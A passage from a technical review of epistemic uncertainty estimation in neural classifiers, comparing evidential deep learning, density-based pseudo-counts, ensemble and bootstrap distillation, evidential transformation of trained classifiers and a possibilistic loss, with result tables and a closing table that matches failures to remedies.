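| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |

The ideal OOD detector flags C first, even though the model's prediction there is perfect. A user who wants to avoid the model's errors should instead flag B, which looks just like the training data.

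To see whether this matters in practice, Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods, including Sensoy's, by regret and by OOD detection. They used CIFAR-10H and treated the share of people who chose each class as its true probability. The regret ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the near-OOD ranking and 0.04 with the far-OOD ranking. Noise alone doesn't explain these low correlations, because regret rankings from two sets of training runs had a correlation of 0.93. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings also agreed well, with a correlation of 0.92.

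The mismatch was smaller in other settings. For a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, the correlations were 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD detection. On CIFAR-10H, they were between 0.22 and 0.53 when the regret used squared error or the zero-one loss instead of the log loss. With 14 methods, a correlation must be above roughly 0.5 to be clearly different from zero, so the results do not rule out a moderate link. But they show that a method's rank on an OOD benchmark is a poor guide to how well it identifies its own avoidable errors.

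If detection is a poor test of faithfulness, a bad detection score is weak evidence too. Hofman and colleagues present the poor results of evidential networks on ImageNet as further evidence that these networks do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The fixed target and the experiments with growing training sets are stronger grounds for doubting evidential uncertainty.

### Tests of the uncertainty itself

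Calculating regret requires several labels for each input, and those labels still only approximate the true probabilities. Regret also includes every kind of error, so a model may have high regret because it is too simple rather than because it has seen too little data. The earlier comparison with retrained networks misses errors that all the networks share.

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes *epistemic calibration*, which needs only one label per input. It groups all inputs for which a model outputs the same second-order distribution. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of that distribution should equal the average squared distance between predictions drawn from it and the actual share of "yes" labels in the group. Suppose the two networks in an ensemble predict 0.6 and 0.8 for every input in a group, so their mean is 0.7.

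| Actual share of "yes" | Reported variance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The ensemble passes in the first row and fails in the second. This test can reveal problems that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose two equally large groups of inputs have a mean prediction of 0.7, one with a narrow spread and the other with a wide spread. If the predicted outcome occurs in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the model is calibrated on average but wrong about both groups.

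However, epistemic calibration does not test whether the spread is the right size. The average squared distance always equals

variance + (actual share − mean prediction)²

The variance therefore cancels out of the comparison, and only the mean has to be right. A network that has collapsed to certainty passes perfectly if its predicted probabilities are calibrated. An evidential network with constant uncertainty nearly passes too. With two classes, ν = 100 and a true probability of 0.9, its optimal Dirichlet has parameters (91, 11) and a mean of 0.892, so the mismatch is about 0.00006 regardless of how much data the network was trained on.

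Hoarau measured epistemic calibration on CIFAR-10, divided into ten yes-or-no tasks. Monte Carlo dropout and a similar method that switches off random connections did well, while random forests did worst among the methods the test was designed for. The main experiments did not include evidential networks. The test is hard to run with large ensembles because it groups inputs by the predictions of every member. With five networks and ten intervals per prediction, there are 100,000 possible groups, most of which would be empty.

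Predicting pairs of labels, the approach of Johnson and colleagues, is a stricter test because it does check the spread.

*Credal* methods output a set of plausible probability vectors instead of a distribution over them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses the standard OOD test for such a method, but repeats Li and colleagues' objection to that test. It also checks how often the set contains the true probabilities and how small the set is. A network that always reports certainty would fail the first check because its tiny sets would often miss the true probabilities, and one that always reports ignorance would fail the second because its sets would be too large to be informative.

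All of these tests compare predictions with labels. Researchers could run them on blurred photographs or sketches of familiar classes, which still have correct labels. But a photograph of a cat has no correct distribution over the ten digits, so these tests can't check a digit classifier's uncertainty on that photograph.

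## Which changes to training or modelling restore a usable signal?

The most promising remedies get the amount of evidence from something other than the classification loss. Some estimate how common similar inputs were in the training data, and others measure how much separately trained networks disagree. Both quantities can change as the training set grows, unlike the fixed target S = K + ν. Methods that convert an existing classifier or swap in a new loss need less computation, but they solve less of the original problem.

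### Evidence from the density of the training data

In a Posterior Network, the design of Charpentier and colleagues, the evidence for class k is

e_k = N_k × (density of class k's training features at f(x))

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k and f(x) is the input's feature vector. The density comes from a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution to fit the data and gives an exact density at every point. A density must integrate to 1 over the whole feature space, so a flow that raises it near the training features has to lower it elsewhere. Evidence that a network outputs directly has no such limit. However, the flow and the feature layers train together on the penalised loss described earlier, so λ still influences the evidence on familiar inputs.

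Density-aware EDL (evidential deep learning), which Yoon and Kim proposed in 2024, adds the density later. It fits Gaussian distributions to the features of a trained network and uses the resulting density when making predictions. Carlotti and colleagues regard this use of density as ad hoc and derive their own formula, *density-informed pseudo-counts*, from a counting argument. In a small region around x, the expected number of training examples is proportional to n · d(x), where n is the size of the training set and d(x) is the density of inputs at x. A share p_k(x) of those examples has label k. With a flat prior, this gives

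α_k = 1 + n · d(x) · p_k(x)

If every estimate were exact, the new version would be equivalent to the Posterior Network formula by Bayes' rule. But it needs only one density estimate instead of one per class, and the classifier and density estimator train separately. The classifier can even be a random forest, since no gradient has to pass through it.

Suppose a three-class classifier predicts (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) at two points, one where training data are dense and one where they are sparse.

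| n | Density d(x) | Total evidence | α | Vacuity | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | (91, 9, 3) | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | (1.09, 1.01, 1.00) | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | (901, 81, 21) | 0.003 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 1 | (1.90, 1.08, 1.02) | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The classifier is equally confident at both points, but the low density at the sparse one moves the prediction back towards equal probabilities. Ten times as much data lowers vacuity at both points. An evidential loss with a fixed target produces neither effect.

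Carlotti and colleagues proved that this Dirichlet narrows onto the true class probabilities as n grows, provided that the density estimate and the classifier both converge to the truth. The prior's share of the mean shrinks to zero, and the variance of each class probability falls roughly as 1/(n · d(x)). At the dense point in the table, the standard deviation of the first class's probability drops from about 0.03 to 0.01. The result depends heavily on the convergence assumption, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a real density estimator converges on images, or how fast.

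### What the density contributes in tests

On CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues used a Wide ResNet and fitted one Gaussian per class to its 640 features. The AUROCs in the table are averages over four runs.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy's method | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| Posterior Networks | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| Density-aware EDL | 88.8% | 0.832 | 0.861 |
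| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 |

The gaps between the new method and the first three methods overstate its benefit. Posterior Networks and density-aware EDL used the architectures from their own published code rather than the Wide ResNet. Sensoy's method used the Wide ResNet, but its accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, so some runs must have failed badly. The ensemble is the fairest comparison, and the new method performs about as well with only one network.

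In an ablation, removing the classifier reduced accuracy to 10% but didn't change the AUROCs. Both AUROCs fell to 0.50 when the density was removed. The method therefore detects OOD inputs by their feature density, much like the detector by Mukhoti and colleagues, which did slightly better on the same two OOD sets. The evidential formula also makes the predicted probabilities less confident on unfamiliar inputs. On house numbers, their squared distance from equal probabilities averaged 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the ensemble.

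In high dimensions, log-densities can fall below −1,000, and exponentiating such a number on a computer gives zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore subtract the training set's mean log-density and divide by its standard deviation before exponentiating. This rescaling preserves the ranking by density, so it doesn't affect AUROC, but neither the evidence nor the vacuity measures how many similar examples the network has seen. With 40,000 training images, an image of average log-density gets 40,000 units of evidence, as if the whole training set resembled it. An image five standard deviations below average still gets about 270 units, and a vacuity of only 0.04. At ten standard deviations below, the evidence is 1.8 and the vacuity 0.85.

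A harder test used spectra from the LAMOST telescope, with galaxies and quasars as the familiar classes and stars as the OOD set. Density-informed pseudo-counts had an AUROC of 0.68, behind the ensemble's 0.74. Posterior Networks scored 0.53. Density-aware EDL scored 0.57, and its accuracy was no better than always guessing "quasar". Carlotti and colleagues suggest that stars share many low-level features with the familiar classes and that the training set was too small for a good density estimate.

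### Do density models fail in high dimensions?

Shen and colleagues argue that density-based evidence is unreliable because densities are hard to estimate even in a moderate number of dimensions. On artificial two-dimensional clusters, Posterior Networks gave higher uncertainty away from the data. Belief Matching, which outputs its evidence directly, gave uncertainty that did not distinguish regions near the data from regions away from it. On images, the density-based methods had no clear advantage.

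To see why, they trained a Posterior Network with only two features, so they could plot its uncertainty over the whole feature space. The flow worked as intended, giving high uncertainty wherever there were no training features. But the network had mapped the OOD images into the same region as the familiar ones. This is feature collapse, and even a perfect density estimate on those two features would have failed, so the experiment doesn't really show that the density estimate was at fault.

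The pixel-level results of Carlotti and colleagues also count against a blanket objection. Their MNIST density model used all 784 pixels directly, so it had no feature layers to collapse, and it separated digits from Japanese characters with an AUROC of 0.9997. But digits are a much easier case than photographs, and for CIFAR-10 they used features instead. They report that the CIFAR-10 model's density estimates for OOD images often stayed high enough to leave the classifier confident.

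Results for Natural Posterior Networks conflict so much that details of the set-up must matter. In the two studies covered earlier, the networks ranked CIFAR-10 and OOD inputs almost backwards. But *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUPR of 87.1 for them with house numbers as the OOD set, compared with 79.1 for Sensoy's method.

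### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Suppose three networks give a "yes" probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one input, and all give 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, but the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, is 0.25 nats for the first input and zero for the second. This disagreement depends on the training data, because networks trained on many examples similar to an input tend to agree on it.

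Shen and colleagues attribute the fixed target to the lack of this kind of variation. A model with only one set of weights has to get the width of its Dirichlet from an artificial target. They recommend first measuring the variation across many networks, then distilling it into a single evidential network.

*Ensemble distillation*, which Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2019, works like this:

1. Train M ordinary classifiers. Shen and colleagues used 100.
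2. Record the M probability vectors that these classifiers predict for each training image.
3. Train one network to output a Dirichlet that makes those vectors as likely as possible.

If the ensemble's predictions for an image average 0.7 for one of two classes, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a Dirichlet with that mean and spread has an S of about 520. If the standard deviation is 0.15, S is about 8. The student network can therefore learn S from the ensemble's probability vectors, which labels can't provide.

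*Bootstrap distillation*, Shen and colleagues' own version, also varies the data by training each of the 100 classifiers on a different random 80% of the training set. This resembles the retraining standard of Jürgens and colleagues. It also has a practical advantage over an ordinary ensemble, whose networks have all trained on the same images and tend to agree about them. With bootstrap distillation, each training image is new to about 20 of the 100 networks.

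Distillation made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC over the four OOD sets was 0.949 for bootstrap distillation, 0.933 for ensemble distillation and 0.943 for Belief Matching. It helped more on CIFAR-100. With mutual information, ensemble distillation scored 0.757, while no ordinary evidential method averaged more than 0.706. With differential entropy, ensemble distillation scored 0.809. Shen and colleagues also report a clear advantage for bootstrap distillation on CIFAR-100.

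The results also depend on the source of the disagreement. A third version distils 100 predictions from a single network with units randomly switched off. Its average AUROC was only 0.878 on CIFAR-10 and 0.588 on CIFAR-100, both below Belief Matching. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images its AUROC was 0.316, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Bootstrap distillation takes about 101 training runs, while Belief Matching takes one. Shen and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 classifiers and found that more was better, especially on CIFAR-100. The student needs one forward pass per input, so the extra training is easiest to justify for a model that will make many predictions. Their comparison leaves out plain ensembles, so it doesn't show how much detection performance distillation loses.

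Subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, so they understate how much predictions would vary across new training sets. In the earlier example of a 70% coin tossed 1,000 times, the standard deviation would be about 0.007 across such subsets, compared with 0.014 across new samples. In real networks, random starting weights add some variation, but not necessarily the right amount.

The second weakness is more serious for OOD detection. The student learns the other networks' disagreement only on training images. If those images are digits, the other networks may disagree strongly about a photograph of a cat, but the student gets no training on that disagreement. Its evidence on the cat depends on how it extrapolates, as with any other evidential network.

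### When disagreement disappears

An ensemble can be uninformative even before distillation. In earlier examples, networks agreed because they had all learned the same average answer or shared the same mistake. Few people can afford to train several large models from scratch, so they usually fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, and the copies may stay too similar to disagree usefully.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) included such ensembles as baselines. Each had three networks trained on the same data in different random orders, apparently starting from the same pretrained weights. The table gives AUROCs from the paper's supplement.

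| Familiar data | OOD data | Top probability | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.874 | 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.836 | 0.494 |
| RACE (reading questions) | MMLU subsets | 0.808 | 0.735 |
| OpenBookQA | MMLU subsets | 0.803 | 0.757 |

The last two rows are for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The ensemble's average prediction was a fair detector in all four tests, but the disagreement between its members was a worse one each time and no better than chance on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 ensemble in the *probly* benchmark reached 0.90 on CIFAR-100 with mutual information.

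On ImageNet, mutual information was again at chance on all three test sets, both for the ensemble and for a network with random units switched off. AUROCs this close to 0.5 in so many tests might also come from an error in computing the score. Shared starting weights are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

The measured disagreement also depends on what counts as one ensemble member. If the predictions of independent networks have a variance of 0.04, averages over groups of ten have a variance of 0.004. Using those averages as members would therefore lower the measured disagreement, even though no network was trained on more data. One proposed explanation for low disagreement among very large networks is that each already works like an average of many smaller ones. If so, adding parameters could reduce the measured uncertainty without reducing the actual uncertainty. Comparing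 the average disagreement on familiar and OOD inputs as the model grows would show whether both shrink, which AUROC alone can't show.

### Converting a trained classifier

The Evidential Transformation Network is for people who already have a good classifier and don't want to retrain it. As Malinin and Gales pointed out, ordinary training leaves S undetermined. For example, the logits (0, −20, −20) and (20, 0, 0) give the same softmax probabilities, but softplus converts the first to about 0.7 total evidence and the second to about 21. Chun and colleagues therefore train the network to choose how much to rescale each input's logits before they are converted to evidence.

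A small network reads the classifier's last hidden features and outputs a distribution over a positive scale factor A. The method draws 20 values of A, computes

α_k = softplus(A · z_k) + b

for each and averages the resulting predictions. The constant b is learned and is the same for every class. Because A is positive, the classes stay in the same order and accuracy doesn't change. The next table shows the effect on the logits (4, 2, −1) with b = 1.

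| A | α | Vacuity | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.9, 1.8, 1.6) | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 1 | (5.0, 3.1, 1.3) | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 10 | (41, 21, 1) | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The small network needs little data. For CIFAR-10, Chun and colleagues set aside 5% of the training images to train it, and for ImageNet they used 10,000 validation images. The training target, again set by hand, is 10,000 for the correct class and 1 for every other class.

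The ImageNet detection tests used three sets: photographs that classifiers often get wrong (ImageNet-A), sketches, and artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R). All three show ImageNet classes, so the tests measure how well a detector notices hard or restyled inputs, not unknown classes. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method and score | Accuracy | ImageNet-A | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
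| Fine-tuned softmax, top probability | 46.0% | 0.705 | 0.678 | 0.674 |
| Laplace approximation, mutual information | 69.8% | 0.836 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| Evidential Transformation Network, top probability | 79.6% | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Evidential Transformation Network, mutual information | 79.6% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.756 |

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. It was the best out-of-distribution detector here, but it lowered accuracy by ten points, and its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its own mistakes (AUROC 0.49). The Evidential Transformation Network detected out-of-distribution inputs well with no loss of accuracy. Its top probability worked better for this than its mutual information, which is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty.

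The softmax row is a weak baseline because fine-tuning on so few images cut that network's accuracy from about 80% to 46%. A comparison with the top probability of the original classifier would be more informative, but the results table omits it. On CIFAR-10, the paper lists identical AUPR and AUROC figures for the fine-tuned softmax network, so at least one set is probably wrong.

ODIN, an older detector that also works on trained classifiers, had a slightly higher average AUROC than the new method on CIFAR-10 (0.873 against 0.865) but a lower one on ImageNet (0.721 against 0.799). Multiplying all logits by one fitted constant did slightly better than the new method at ranking ImageNet mistakes by top probability but much worse at OOD detection with mutual information. The OOD result supports using a separate scale factor for each input.

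In the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the method's benefits are "largely empirical rather than theoretical". They add that if one scale factor is enough to turn logits into Dirichlet parameters, this may reflect a limitation of evidential training itself. They also note that the method needs the logits and last hidden features, which companies often don't expose when customers can reach a model only through an online interface. Because the small network reads the same final features as the classifier, it can't recover a difference that feature collapse has already removed.

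### A loss based on possibility theory

Ni and colleagues respond to a different criticism, that evidential losses have no principled connection to epistemic uncertainty. They replace probability with possibility theory, in which the most plausible option has a plausibility of 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, with no fixed total. Under complete ignorance, every option has a plausibility of 1.

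The plausibility of a set of network weights is exp(−training loss) divided by its highest possible value. A prediction for an input is as plausible as the best-fitting weights that produce it. Uncertainty defined this way falls as data accumulate. For a coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, the most plausible chance of heads is 0.7, and a fair coin has a plausibility of 0.44. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the plausibility of a fair coin drops to 0.0003.

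Finding the best weights for every possible prediction is impractical, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training image without affecting its fit to the others. They report experiments that support this assumption. But it makes the plausibility of a prediction depend only on that image's own label, as if each label were a single toss of a different coin rather than one of many tosses of the same coin. Carlotti and colleagues found that ordinary evidential training treats labels the same way. The approximation therefore seems to lose the property that made the exact definition attractive.

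The network outputs α_k = softplus(z_k) + 1, and training reduces the largest log ratio between the plausibility the network assigns to a prediction and the plausibility under this approximation. A penalty on the squared α of the wrong classes keeps their evidence low. The log ratio keeps falling as the evidence e for the correct class grows. With three classes and α = (1 + e, 1, 1), it is 0.59 at e = 2, 0.17 at e = 10 and 0.02 at e = 100. The penalty does not apply to the correct class, so, as with Sensoy's loss, nothing limits that evidence, and vacuity on familiar inputs depends partly on when training stops.

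Detection results are good for a loss that takes about ten lines of code and needs one network and no OOD examples. The table gives AUPRs, with familiar images as the positive class. F-EDL is a recent evidential method that uses a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
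| Sensoy's method | 79.1 | 84.2 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 88.4 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| Possibilistic loss | 91.7 | 89.4 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Ensemble | 86.9 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Ensemble with possibilistic loss | 94.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 80.9 |

The possibilistic loss clearly improves on Sensoy's method, but on house numbers it differs from F-EDL by no more than the variation between runs. Ni and colleagues took the results for Sensoy's method and F-EDL from an earlier paper, which makes small gaps even harder to interpret. The loss also did well when some classes were rare. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose rarest class had 1% as many images as its most common, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 63.7% for F-EDL, and its detection was similar or slightly better. These tests measure ranking, so they don't show whether the possibilistic derivation made the level of uncertainty more meaningful.

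### Matching the remedy to the failure

The table includes three remedies from earlier sections: the correct-evidence term for stalled training, distance-preserving constraints for feature collapse, and outlier exposure.

| Failure | Diagnostic | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ or the stopping time sets the level of uncertainty | Train on larger samples and with different values of λ, and see which one changes average vacuity | Density-based evidence, or distillation from networks trained on different subsets | Rescaled densities aren't real counts; distillation can take about 100 extra training runs |
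| Familiar inputs get almost no evidence because training has stalled | Count training examples with vacuity above 0.99 and compare accuracy with a softmax network | Replace ReLU, weaken the penalty or add the correct-evidence term | Little gain in detection when training was already going well |
| Evidence stays high far from the data | Test noise and scaled-up inputs | Density of training features | Fails if OOD inputs share the features of familiar ones |
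| Feature collapse | Check whether OOD features fall inside the training clusters | Distance-preserving constraints, or features from a general-purpose network | Results depend on the architecture, and the useful distances depend on the task |
| Ensemble members agree on everything | Compare average disagreement on familiar and OOD inputs | Different starting weights and different training subsets | Higher cost, and members can still share a mistake |
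| A trained classifier has no meaningful S | Compare its top probability with any new score | Evidential Transformation Network or Laplace approximation | The first still uses a hand-set target; the second can reduce accuracy |
| A known type of OOD input gets through | Test on held-out examples of that type | Outlier exposure | Weaker on OOD inputs unlike the training outliers |
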